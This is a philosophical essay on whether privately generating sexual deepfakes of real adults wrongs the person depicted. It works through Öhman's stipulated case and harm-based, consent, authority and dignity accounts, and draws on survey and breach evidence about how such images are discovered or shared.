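# Should AI systems refuse to make private sexual or degrading depictions of real people?

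## The question and the case that isolates it

Generative AI systems can produce pictures, video, audio and text that depict a real person doing almost anything, including things the person never did and would hate to be seen doing. Some users ask for sexual or degrading material about people they know. Suppose a user uploads a photograph from a colleague's beach holiday and asks for a version in which she is naked, adding that nobody else will ever see it. The colleague posted the photograph for her friends, and nobody has asked her about this use of it. Does the user wrong her by making the picture? Should the AI system comply?

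A *depiction* is a picture, video, audio clip or text that represents a particular person, whether or not what it shows ever happened. *Private generation* means making a depiction for one's own use, with no intention of showing it to anyone, which is what the user claims to want. *Distribution* means showing, sending or publishing the depiction to anyone other than its maker, even in a single message to one friend. Few writers on the subject doubt that distributing a fake nude of a colleague wrongs her, but they disagree about private generation. The question concerns only adults. Sexual depictions of minors fall under separate prohibitions, on separate grounds, and are not in dispute here.

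A colleague is a realistic example. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 items of AI-made sexual imagery of real people on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities. Earlier studies of dedicated "nudification" services and collections of downloadable models had put that share at 4.7%, so part of the increase may be due to the difference in sources. Still, private individuals now make up a large share of the targets, at least in images that people request and trade publicly. Nobody has a comparable count of the images that people make and keep to themselves.

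Given photographs of a person, current AI tools can produce highly realistic images or videos of them in many kinds of scene, including sexual ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks. The review also cites a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Text is even easier to produce, since a chatbot that can write fiction can write an explicit story about a named person. *Dangerous by Design*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that monitors large technology companies, describes apps that turn real people into sexually explicit chatbots. If the objection to a fake nude is that it looks real, that objection doesn't apply to an erotic story, because nobody mistakes a story for a recording.

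Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that before 2022, making a convincing fake took time and experience with photo-editing software. Early AI generators existed, but their results often looked false. Much better image generators appeared in 2022. One of them, Stable Diffusion, was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its files and run it on their own machine, outside the developer's control. Within months, enthusiasts had built additions that could depict a given person from a handful of ordinary social media or yearbook photographs. Kamachee and colleagues see video generation following the same course.

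Businesses have since begun selling "undressing" apps that let unskilled users make such images quickly and cheaply, often from one photograph of a face, as Bernard (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites that offer this service, with more than 40 million visitors a month in total and prices from about a dollar an image. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), investigators set up app-store accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old boy and found 135 such apps available to him. People can also ask general-purpose assistants for these images, as the controversy over sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok showed in January 2026.

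### Öhman's case

The request about the holiday photograph combines several worries. The user may be lying about keeping the picture private, or may change their mind after a quarrel. Someone may steal the phone, or the colleague may happen to see the picture on a screen. Carl Öhman, then a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, devised a case that removes all these risks.

In Öhman's case, a person A posts a video of themselves online. Another person, B, feeds the footage to a deep-learning program, knowing that A would disapprove, and gets a realistic pornographic video in which A's face replaces the face of an actor. The result is a *deepfake*: a realistic image, video or audio clip of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI. Öhman then stipulates two things about B's technology:

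1. A can never find out about the video.
2. Nobody can distribute the video to anyone else.

Most people, Öhman claims, will still think that B does something wrong. (Öhman goes on to ask how B's act differs from a private sexual fantasy, which is a puzzle of its own.)

The case includes guarantees that no real technology offers because distribution and discovery are so obviously bad for A that, while either is possible, they can account for any verdict we reach. Ruling both out shows whether they are the whole objection or whether something about making the depiction also needs explaining. Öhman makes a similar argument in an interview with Malbas (2019), *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*. If a deepfake were wrong only because it might ruin someone's reputation, an app that only one user could open, perhaps with a fingerprint, would be morally neutral. Öhman thinks our intuition rejects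 that conclusion, in which case damage to reputation cannot be the whole objection.

Claire Benn, a philosopher at Cambridge, narrows the question in a similar way in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025) and adds a reason for doing so. Benn sets aside uses that are wrong whatever the tool, such as grooming a child, and considers the remaining arguments against deepfake pornography that someone consumes alone: it may corrupt the viewer, encourage violence against other people, or degrade women as a group. Benn is sympathetic to much of this, but the arguments depend on a causal link between pornography and harm that researchers have found very hard to establish. Even if the link is real, the arguments leave out the person in the picture. The colleague from the beach, for example, has no special standing to complain that the user has coarsened their own character. Benn asks what the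 person depicted can object to, and Öhman's case raises that question most clearly.

Öhman offered no data on what most people think, but Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) have since collected some. In *Violation of my body*, they asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them and that they did not know it existed. The researchers varied who made the video, what it showed and why it was made, and respondents rated making it separately from sharing it. Of the sexual scenarios, respondents objected least to an intimate partner making the video for their own sexual pleasure, but 82% still called that somewhat or totally unacceptable.

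This fits Öhman's claim, though not perfectly. Respondents were asked to assume they didn't know about the video, which is close to the first stipulation, but nobody told them it could never get out, so some may have been reacting to that risk. It is also awkward to ask people how they feel about something they would never know about, since they have to picture it to answer.

The disapproval is not universal, either. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales and found that around a quarter accepted, or felt neutral about, viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes of people who had not agreed. Because that figure covers sharing and selling as well as making, it provides little evidence about Öhman's case in particular. But it suggests that an argument that assumes everyone is revolted will not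 persuade a fair number of people.

The stipulations also limit what the case can settle. If B wrongs A even with both guarantees in place, then the user with the holiday photograph wrongs the colleague too, and the risk of a leak makes the wrong worse. But if B does not wrong A, the user might still wrong the colleague. Private generation is defined by what the user intends, and intending to keep a file private doesn't make a leak impossible. The file can still be copied, and exposing someone to a serious risk without asking them may itself be wrong.

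### Wrong, criminal, or something to refuse

People tend to confuse three questions: whether making the depiction is wrong, whether it should be a crime, and whether an AI system should refuse to make it. Answering one does not settle the others. *Refusal* means any way a system declines a request, whether the model itself declines or a filter around it blocks the result.

Suppose a man draws a detailed nude of a colleague in a notebook, enjoys it, and burns the page. One can think that he wrongs her and still not want police officers reading notebooks. In the interview with Malbas, Öhman similarly calls the bare intuition that deepfake pornography is unethical "insufficient as a basis for regulatory action". Civil liability is a separate matter. Keren-Paz (2025), a scholar of private law, argues that creating at least some intimate fakes should not give rise to liability in tort, the branch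 of law under which one person sues another for a wrong. But legislators in the United Kingdom made it a criminal offence in 2025 to create sexual deepfakes without consent, as Desroches and colleagues note.

Making an image can also be a crime without wronging the person in it. Benn mentions that British law forbids photographing a witness in a courtroom. The photographer would break the law even if the witness were delighted to pose. Since the witness would have no complaint, the reason would have to do with protecting trials in general.

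Refusing to make an image can be reasonable even when making it would not be wrong and should not be a crime. Suppose a wife asks an AI system for a nude picture of her husband, who has willingly agreed to it. She wrongs nobody, and there is no good reason to criminalize what she does. But the system has only a photograph and a sentence claiming permission, and a stalker could type the same sentence. A company might reasonably have its system refuse all such requests, including hers. Whether that is the right policy depends on how often people lie, how bad the results are when they do, and what honest users lose, but none of those facts affects whether she did anything wrong.

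### Harm, wronging and four explanations

The moral question requires a distinction between harming and wronging someone, which ordinary speech often blurs. A *harm* is a setback to a person's interests, such as health, reputation, relationships or peace of mind. *Wronging* someone means violating a duty owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint of their own. The two usually happen together, as when a mugger breaks somebody's arm, but not always. If two friends apply for the same job and the better candidate gets it, the other suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged them. Suppose instead that a neighbour takes your bicycle without asking while you are abroad, rides it carefully, and returns it cleaner than before. You are no worse off and may never know, but many people would say the neighbour has wronged you, because it was your bicycle and you had not agreed. It is disputed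 whether such cases are really harmless, and the answer matters a good deal to the moral question.

A *pro tanto wrong* is an act with a moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because you are driving an injured stranger to hospital, you do the right thing, but the broken promise still counts against it. You also owe your friend an apology, or at least an explanation, which suggests that the promise still mattered even though something more urgent outweighed it. Calling private generation a pro tanto wrong leaves open how serious the wrong is and whether anything could justify it.

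There are four main accounts of what the wrong might be, and the people Brigham and colleagues surveyed voiced something like each of them without philosophical prompting.

On the *harm* account, making the depiction wrongs the colleague only if it sets back one of her interests, so B in Öhman's case appears to have done nothing wrong. One respondent expressed roughly this view about a partner's video: "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok".

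Benn defends the *consent* account, which holds that making a sexual image of someone without their consent wrongs them, much as a sexual act without consent does. Lack of consent was the most common reason respondents gave for finding the videos unacceptable.

On the *authority* account, people have an interest in deciding what others may do with their *likeness*, the features that make them recognisable, such as face, body and voice. As one respondent put it, "My body and how it looks belongs to me". *Deepfakes at face value*, a philosophical article, argues that even a harmless deepfake can subvert this interest.

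On the *dignity* account, the maker treats the person depicted as less than a person, for instance as a thing to use. The respondent who called making a sexual video "disrespectful" was at least hinting at this idea.

These accounts overlap, and someone could hold two or three of them at once, but they lead to different conclusions in some cases. If a person consents to a picture that still degrades them, there is no objection on the consent account, but there might be one on the dignity account. In the mildest scenario in the survey, a partner secretly makes a video of the respondent playing a sport, for entertainment. Only 32% of respondents objected, although this also uses someone's likeness without asking. Anyone who bases the whole objection on authority over one's likeness has to explain why so many more people mind the sexual video than the sports one.

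## Whether an image nobody else sees can harm the person in it

The simplest defence of B, the maker in Öhman's case, is that nobody gets hurt. This defence draws on a liberal rule now known as the *harm principle*. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may exercise power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that Mill meant the rule to restrain public opinion as well as the law.

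Mill's principle limits what other people may do to B. It leaves open what B may do to A, so someone can accept it completely and still think that B wrongs A. Showing that B doesn't wrong A requires the stronger claim that only harmful acts wrong anybody.

Mill's principle doesn't imply the stronger claim, though it is easy to move from one to the other, partly because a respectable argument connects them. In Edwards's sketch of it, the state may impose a duty on people only if breaching it would give somebody else a grievance, and nobody has a grievance unless the breach harms them or risks doing so. The stronger claim is a premise in this argument for Mill's principle, so people who accept his limit on coercion for other reasons need not believe it.

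With the stronger claim in place, the permissive argument about Öhman's case is short:

1. An act wrongs a person only if it harms them.
2. Making an image that nobody else will ever see or learn of does not harm the person in it.
3. So making such an image does not wrong the person in it.

The conclusion follows, provided that "harm" means the same thing in both premises. Much of the trouble with the argument comes from that proviso.

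### Harm that nobody notices

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argues in *Harm and Self-Interest* that one person harms another by invading an interest, meaning something in which the other has a stake and so stands to gain or lose. Wanting something badly is not enough to give you a stake in it. Football fans with no money on the match may be miserable when their team loses, but most suffer no setback to their interests. A want creates an interest only if it is stable and deep-rooted, and if its object is something the person can reasonably hope for and do something about.

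Edwards reports that Feinberg later added a second condition for the purposes of the harm principle, under which a setback to someone's interests counts as harm only if it also wrongs them by violating their rights. This keeps fair competition, such as beating a friend to a job, outside the criminal law. But the permissive argument is meant to settle whether B wrongs A, so we can't assume an answer at the start and need to test whether A's interests are set back.

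Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that something can be bad for you even if you never find out about it. His example is a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face. If what you don't know can't hurt you, this man suffers no misfortune as long as he never feels the effects. But Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is already bad. If it became bad only when they discovered it, it would be hard to see what they were unhappy about.

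Feinberg also argues that people can be harmed by events they never learn about. In one of his cases, someone spreads a libel about you among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They come to scorn you, but you never hear of it. Feinberg thinks the libel still harms you because you have an interest in your good name itself, as well as in avoiding embarrassment and lost income. In another case, a man spends thirty years building an institution, which collapses in disgrace a month before he dies. His friends hide the news and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks the collapse harmed him because his goal failed, even though he had the satisfaction of believing it was secure.

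These cases are good evidence that people can be harmed without feeling it, but weaker evidence that B harms A. The libel victim has lost the respect of hundreds of people, the founder has lost an institution, and the man in Nagel's example has false friends. In Öhman's case, A's reputation, work and friendships may all be unchanged. The case requires nothing new except a file that only B can open and whatever B thinks and feels.

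Feinberg does mention two cases closer to Öhman's, those of a trespasser who takes a single unobserved step onto a landowner's property and a spouse who has a secret affair. He counts both as invasions of an interest, but grants that one can doubt whether such interests are rational, and that some critics think the second treats another person's affections as property. An interest in nobody ever making a sexual image of you seems open to similar doubt. Some people may have it by Feinberg's own test. An actress who has turned down every nude scene she was offered has a settled aim and has made sacrifices for it. The colleague with the holiday photograph has probably never formed such an aim, though she would object at once if asked. It would be odd if B harmed the actress and not the colleague.

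Saying that everybody has this interest, whether or not they have thought about it, would not be enough to explain the harm. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, illustrates this with a deliberately silly example. Sally claims that a man wrongs someone on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing it. Her claim explains nothing unless she can show how the singing makes that person's life go worse. Healey is criticizing the philosopher David Owens, who posits interests in having the power to permit or forbid, but the example is also a problem for anyone who says that B's video harms A without explaining how.

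### Whether the effect must be tangible

A defender of premise 2 can therefore accept that harm need not be felt and still insist that it must affect how the person is doing in some tangible way. *Deepfakes at face value* assesses Öhman's case by this standard and finds no harm: A suffers no physical or mental damage, and nothing else in A's life changes. (The article treats this as a failing of harm-based accounts, since it holds that B does wrong.)

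One way to make "tangible" more precise is to say that an act harms you only if it worsens your prospects in life, by taking away valuable opportunities or your ability to use them. Edwards's examples are the closure of local factories, which takes away people's chance of a job, and broken arms, which stop them from doing the jobs that remain. A rude remark or an airport search usually does neither. The secret video and the unobserved step onto somebody's land are both harmless by this standard.

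Nagel would call it arbitrary to require that a misfortune be unpleasant. In his main example, a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, and a custodian meets all his remaining needs, yet most of us would call the injury a terrible misfortune for him. The example is a strong objection to the requirement. But the injury also destroys nearly every opportunity the man had, so someone who thinks harm must be tangible can agree with Nagel about this case and still deny that ridiculing someone behind their back harms them.

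There is some reason to doubt that people can be harmed by something they never learn about. Feinberg argues that if a libel can harm a living person who never hears of it, it can also harm a dead one. But in *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) says that most people seem to deny that anything can harm us after we die. Anyone who agrees with them, but still thinks an undiscovered libel can harm the living, has to explain the difference. Perhaps it is enough that the living still exist, but the answer isn't obvious. I would not use this dispute to decide Öhman's case.

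### What the maker does next

Another challenge to premise 2 is that making the video might change how B sees A, and so how B treats A. *Deepfakes at face value* rejects the suggestion that B harms A by coming to see A as a sexual object, because A never meets B and B never deals with anyone else about A.

Öhman stipulated neither of those things, however, so the case doesn't exclude every ordinary harm. Both of its guarantees could hold even if A and B see each other at work. Suppose the user with the holiday photograph is the colleague's manager, who watches the video for months, takes her less and less seriously in meetings, and promotes somebody else. She has suffered a tangible loss, though she will never know why.

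How much this matters depends on whether making such videos changes people's behaviour. The people who make them may already think of their colleagues in this way, in which case the manager would have passed her over anyway. Benn's caution about the causal link between pornography and harm applies here too. The objection also doesn't apply to makers who have no dealings with the person. *Deepfakes at face value* describes a version in which a program picks people at random from collections of public photographs, so B never learns who is in the video and can hardly treat that person worse because of it.

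### Distress at what people do in private

Now suppose that the colleague never learns of any particular picture, but knows that anyone with her photographs could make one and that some people do. The thought disgusts her. Is her distress a harm?

Edwards reports that, for Feinberg, merely distressing, offending or irritating someone does not set back their interests. Feinberg did accept a separate *offence principle*, which holds that preventing serious offence to others is a good reason for a criminal prohibition. But it would be dangerous to apply that principle when people are offended only by knowing that something happens in private. A man's disgust at knowing that his neighbours are a gay couple would then be a reason to ban what they do in bed. Any private act could be prohibited if enough people hated the idea of it.

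The colleague's complaint does seem better than the neighbour's, because she is the person in the picture, while the couple next door are not doing anything to him or with anything of his. Both complainants are distressed, and he may be the more upset of the two, so the difference must lie in some claim she has over sexual pictures of herself. Being upset can't give her that claim, and if she has it, B violates it whether or not she is upset.

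Knowing about the practice can still cause ordinary harm. If it leads her to take down her photographs or stop going on trips with people from work, she has lost something of value. Edwards makes the same point about offensive jokes, which may be harmless in themselves but do harm when they drive someone out of the life of a workplace. This is a reason to worry about how common private generation becomes and how widely people know about it. It does not count against B in particular, because a video she can never learn of cannot affect her decisions.

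### The careful trespasser

Premise 2 is therefore defensible if harm has to be tangible and B's conduct towards A stays the same, but Premise 1 is harder to defend.

Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) gives the best-known counterexample. While you are out, a stranger uses keys to enter your home without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, leaves everything clean, and is too light to wear out the mattress. You never find out. Most people would say he has wronged you, although you are no worse off in any way you could point to. Philosophers call this a *bare wronging*, an act that wrongs someone by violating a right of theirs without setting back any of their other interests.

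Archard (2014) describes someone putting a swab in another person's mouth without her agreement, painlessly and harmlessly, and without force or deception. Again, most people will think she has a complaint. The gravest example, which *Deepfakes at face value* takes from earlier work, is the rape of an unconscious person who never learns of it and suffers no injury or trauma. Hardly anyone would deny that this seriously wrongs the victim. But if harm has to be tangible, premise 1 implies that it does not wrong the victim at all.

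A defender of the harm principle has several possible answers.

One option is to widen the notion of harm. Feinberg counts the unobserved step inside the gates as an invasion of the landowner's interest in exclusive possession, so on that view the nap harms you too. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Edwards quotes, goes further and says that you harm someone by making that person worse off than he or she was "or is entitled to be". This could save premise 1, but it would undermine premise 2. If a nap that nobody notices can set back your interest in having your bed to yourself, a video that nobody notices might set back A's interest in controlling sexual images of themselves. We could not call the video harmless until we had settled what A is entitled to. The permissive argument needs a wide sense of "harm" for its first premise to be plausible and a narrow one for its second, so it doesn't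 establish its conclusion.

Another answer is that the napper only seems to wrong you. Real intruders break things and frighten people, and perhaps we react to the napper as we would to them, even when we're told he does no damage. I think this has some force against the nap, and more against Öhman's case, where *Deepfakes at face value* itself concedes that intuitions have reached a stalemate. It has very little force against the rape case, and one counterexample is enough to refute premise 1.

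Edwards gives up premise 1 and keeps a version of the harm principle. He accepts that a harmless trespasser wrongs you, but argues that a ban on all trespass can prevent harm even though some of the acts it covers are harmless. If the law banned only harmful trespass, more people would enter houses they believed to be empty, and some would find the owner at home. Householders would spend more on security or feel less at ease. Ripstein and others object that this gets the reason wrong, because the napper wronged you and not some future householder. The objection is fair if Edwards's reasoning is meant to explain the wrong. The reasoning can stand as a defence of a limit on the law, but it doesn't help B, whose defence needed premise 1.

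Healey suggests a way to keep interests central to morality without premise 1. He illustrates it with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a rule that lets strangers use your bed whenever they like, because of your interests in privacy and autonomy. You are therefore entitled to expect people to stay out, and the napper wrongs you by violating that expectation, whether or not this nap sets back your interests.

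The same reasoning applies quite easily to the holiday photograph. A rule that let anyone make sexual images of anyone else, provided they meant to keep them private, would expose people to leaks, discovery and worse treatment by those around them. The colleague could reasonably reject it. Öhman's case is harder, because we can imagine a narrower rule that permits only images nobody else can ever see or discover. A's reputation would be safe under that rule, but everyone would still know that the people around them were allowed to do this and might be doing it. That seems to be a real burden, but it is close to the neighbour's distress at knowing about the couple next door, and we have seen why distress alone shouldn't decide the matter. To reject the narrower rule, A would probably need a further reason why their body or likeness is not available for this use.

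So refuting premise 1 doesn't show that B wrongs A. The counterexamples involve napping in your bed and swabbing someone's mouth, while B works on a computer with footage that A chose to post. Someone who thinks B does nothing wrong can accept the counterexamples and deny that using a person's likeness is enough like using their bed or swabbing their mouth.

### From the stipulated case to the photograph

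On the harm account, if only tangible harm counts, B does not wrong A as long as the video does not affect how B treats A. The same conclusion does not follow for the user with the holiday photograph, whose picture could get out. Edwards notes that some versions of the harm principle cover acts that create an unjustified risk of harm as well as acts that cause it. Even a tiny risk can be unjustified when the possible harm is great and there is little reason to take the risk.

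Whether the user's risk is justified depends on how often such pictures leak, what happens to the people in them when they do, and whether making them changes how the makers behave. It also depends on what the user would lose by settling for a picture of an invented person. To use made-up numbers, a harm theorist might reasonably accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a leak, but if the chance were one in twenty, the user would be risking a colleague's reputation and peace of mind for a picture, without asking her.

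## How private images come to be found or shared

The guarantees in Öhman's case do not hold for the user with the holiday photograph. The picture will be stored on a phone or laptop, and perhaps also on the servers of the company whose system made it. It can stop being private in roughly four ways: someone close to the user finds it, the company loses control of its copy, the user shows it to someone, or the user threatens to show it.

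### Discovery at home

Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, collected 134 Reddit posts describing particular cases of deepfake pornography. Makers wrote 30 of the posts, people depicted wrote 43, and bystanders who had come across or heard about images of somebody else wrote 61. In 54 posts, the maker was the bystander's current or former partner.

People discover these images in ordinary ways. One woman looked through her boyfriend's recently deleted photos and found AI-made nudes of a friend of theirs. Another found emails connected with AI-made sexual images of women her partner knew on a laptop the couple shared. A man came across a folder on his brother's computer. A fourth poster noticed repeated visits to "nudify" websites on her partner's computer and learned that he had been making images of her. None of these makers had to share anything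 to be found out, and running an open-weight model at home would not have protected them, because people found the evidence at home.

Reddit posts can't show how often private images are found or shared. An image that nobody finds will appear there only if its maker confesses, so the posts heavily overrepresent discovered images. One man confessed that he had put the face of a woman he knew onto the bodies of pornographic performers. He wrote that he had neither shared nor kept the results. He felt guilty enough to think about suicide, and he worried that apologizing to her would only hurt her.

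### Breaches at the company

A careful user can delete files and lock their laptop, but can do little about copies that a company keeps. In 2025, a leak at Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator, exposed a large collection of such copies. The leak showed that people were using ordinary women's yearbook photographs to make AI pornography, according to *A Massive Breach Reveals the Truth Behind 'Secret Desires AI'*, a podcast from 404 Media, the news site that broke the story.

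The company had left nearly two million images and videos open to the public, along with women's names, workplaces and universities, according to a Mashable article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. That total includes source photographs, among them "at least one yearbook photo", so the number of fakes is smaller. The names and workplaces matter as much as the number of files, because they would let a stranger who opened a picture identify the person in it.

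Other services have had similar failures. OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) records that a security researcher found an unsecured database belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean company. It held more than 90,000 explicit AI-made images, some of them deepfakes of celebrities. In April 2026, a database from MyLovely.AI, which reportedly had 106,362 registered users, appeared on a dark web forum. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that it contained email addresses, explicit images and the exact wording of users' requests. MyLovely.AI offers conversations with invented characters, so many of the images may not show real people. But a leaked request that names a colleague would reveal what the user had asked for, even if the image no longer existed.

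Calculating a rate from these cases would require knowing how many services have kept their files safe. It would also require knowing how often someone who knew the woman in a picture opened it, since a publicly accessible file may never be viewed.

### Makers who share or threaten

The user might also choose to show the picture to someone. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 25 Australian adults in June 2024. A recruitment company found them among people who had agreed to be contacted for research. Fifteen had been the target of sexual fakes or of threats to make or share them, and ten had made or shared sexual fakes of other people. People who had made an image without showing it to anyone were eligible, but all ten had both made and shared images.

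The interviews don't show that nearly all makers share their images, because ten volunteers are too few to give a rate, and someone who has kept an image secret has an obvious reason not to tell a researcher about it. They also contain little evidence of people making an image privately and later deciding to share it, since many of the images were meant for others from the start. One man, whom the researchers call Eugene, made sexual fakes of an ex-partner and put them in fake dating profiles. Luca made fakes of his friends for their stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts.

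Two of the interviewees described motives that might also tempt someone who began privately to share an image. Jesse sent fakes of a former lover, who was also an employee, to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. He said he would not normally hurt anybody, but the break-up had left him out of control with anger. A user who makes a picture of a colleague they like may be as angry with her a year later, and will still have the picture. Louis enjoyed his friends' admiration for his skill, and recalled them asking how he had done it. Someone might make a picture out of curiosity, be pleased with how well it came out, and show it to one friend.

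Threats can do damage even if no one carries them out. Zara turned down a friend who was interested in her, and he told her that he could make naked pictures of her and send them to people. Four of the fifteen victims described demands for money after meeting someone online. Such a threat can work without a picture, as long as the victim believes that one exists or soon could. These cases are a reason to worry about how easy the tools are to use, but they are weaker evidence about pictures that people meant to keep to themselves.

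### How many makers share

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States for *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (2026). Overall, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of someone without permission, according to Hedrih's summary of the results, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026). That figure combines the three kinds of conduct, so we can't tell from it how many people who made a deepfake also shared it.

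Makers' stated motives are limited evidence of whether they kept the images private. Makers most often said that they wanted to experiment with the technology or that they were showing off, while sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Among makers, 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12% did it for financial gain, compared with 26% and 20% of sharers. A picture that stays hidden can't destroy a reputation, so at least a fifth of these makers probably weren't making images only for themselves. Those who were curious about the technology could have kept the pictures private.

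In a survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in Spain, reported in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026), 11.8% said they had made fake sexual content of someone close to them, such as a friend, relative or colleague, and 12.6% said they had spread such content. The two answers were strongly associated, with a contingency coefficient of 0.432 (it would be zero if they were unrelated). If this coefficient comes from the two yes-or-no answers, about 80 of the 143 people who reported making such content, or 56%, also reported spreading it.

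This inference is rough for several reasons. Makers who spread fakes may have spread ones that other people made and kept their own private. Respondents who clicked "yes" without reading would make the two answers look more closely linked than they are. Some of the sample were under 18. Most importantly, the 56% covers everyone who made a fake, including those who made it in order to share it. To judge the user with the holiday photograph, we would want to know how many people who made an image intending to keep it later showed it to somebody. None of these studies measured that. Measuring it would take a very large sample, because makers are hard to find. When the child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 young Americans for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), only 24 said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else.

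Asking people what they would do is easier but less informative than finding out what they have done. Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* describes an anonymous survey in which 213 heterosexual men rated how likely they would be to make sexual deepfakes in fictional scenarios. Men who tended to excuse harmful behaviour were more willing, while traits such as narcissism made no detectable difference. The men were also more willing to depict a celebrity than someone they knew, but in the three-country survey, the most common targets of people who had actually done something were current or former sexual partners. These results don't contradict each other, because the samples differ, but they are a reason not to treat stated willingness as a guide to conduct.

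### What the person depicted suffers

*Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 articles from psychology and the social sciences and found little research on what victims experience. The most detailed accounts come from *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same 25 interviews. Of the fifteen victims, nine reported that someone had made an image of them and eight that someone had shared one. About half had received threats. Many had experienced more than one of these things, so it is hard to say how much of their suffering came from each.

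Some of the harms depend on other people seeing the image. Someone posted sexual fakes of a woman called Taylor under her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content. One of her managers followed the account, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side job. Kim's mother started getting messages about the pictures of Kim. Several victims described the strain of having to prove that a picture was fake without knowing how. Nearly everyone counts such setbacks to work, reputation and family life as harm.

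There is less evidence about images that someone made and did not share. The woman who found the nudify sites on her partner's computer is probably the best example, since Le and Döring's account of her post mentions no sharing. She described shock and betrayal, felt physically unwell, and did not know whether to leave. She was upset partly because her partner had broken his promise to give up pornography. Some commenters saw nothing wrong in what he had done, since the couple were already intimate. A colleague in her position would have had no such relationship with the maker, and might feel less betrayed but more afraid.

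A woman who learns of a private image of herself has reason to be afraid, because she usually can't check whether anyone else has seen it. The maker may say that nobody has, but the maker also kept the image secret from her. Kim said of not knowing whether an image had got out: "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." She became withdrawn and gave up social media. Zara described constant anxiety about pictures that her friend had only threatened to make. Henry, Beard and Given (2026) found in *‘It’s still abuse’* that people judge making an image for personal use less harshly than making one to distribute, but a woman who discovers such an image may suffer many of the same fears in either case.

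Discovery can also hurt people the images don't depict. The woman who found the emails on the shared laptop ended the relationship, and then had to decide whether to tell the other women. Telling them would cause them distress, but keeping quiet would leave them trusting a man who had made sexual images of them, with no chance to decide whether to avoid him or go to the police.

The makers seldom expected any of this. One maker, John, told the researchers that he and the others hadn't cared much about the woman's side because they assumed the images would never get back to her. He had assumed that the first stipulation of Öhman's case held in his own life.

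### One million private images

Even a small chance of discovery can affect many people if enough people make such images. Suppose that people make one million private images, each of a different person, and that each image has a 0.5% chance of becoming known, either because somebody finds it or because the maker shares it. Both numbers are made up for illustration. The expected number of people affected is:

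1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000

The result is only as reliable as the 0.5% chance, which nobody has measured. The chances in the table's other rows are just as hypothetical.

| Chance that each image becomes known | People affected per million images |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 |

The figure in the bottom row is 5,000 times the one in the top row, and the evidence doesn't narrow the range much. The Spanish survey gives only limited support to the bottom row because it covers all makers, and people who intend to keep an image to themselves presumably share it less often than people who made it to show off. The top row looks optimistic given how easily partners and relatives have come across these files, though we hear only about the files they found.

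The risk also depends on how long the user keeps the picture. If 0.5% is the chance that it becomes known in a single year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. That would raise the expected number from 5,000 to nearly 49,000. Deleting the picture after a day would greatly reduce the risk, provided that the company also deleted its copy.

An average can also hide whether images leak a few at a time or all at once. Suppose one company holds all million images and faces a 0.5% chance of a breach that exposes every image. The expected number exposed is again 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. The company could run for years without an incident, so we could learn little about the risk from its record.

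On the original figures, the user with the holiday photograph exposes the colleague to a 1-in-200 chance that the picture becomes known. How bad that is depends on who learns of it, since a flatmate who glimpses the picture and says nothing does her much less damage than a workplace group chat. Even so, it is a lot to impose on her for the sake of a picture. (Whether a refusal would prevent the picture or just send the user to another tool is a further question.)

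### Whether private images prevent something worse

Private images might also prevent some harm, which the calculation so far leaves out. Someone who can make a picture alone might be less inclined to pester a colleague for nudes, film her secretly, or trade real intimate images with other men. If so, private generation could prevent more harm than it causes, even though some of the pictures are found or shared.

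Private generation would not need to prevent many harmful acts to offset the harm from exposed images. If each image had a 0.5% chance of exposure, it would have to prevent one act as bad as an exposure for every 200 images. At a 5% chance, it would have to prevent one for every 20. Offsetting the harm would matter a good deal to a harm theorist deciding whether people should make such images at all, though it would not answer the complaint of a woman whose own picture got out.

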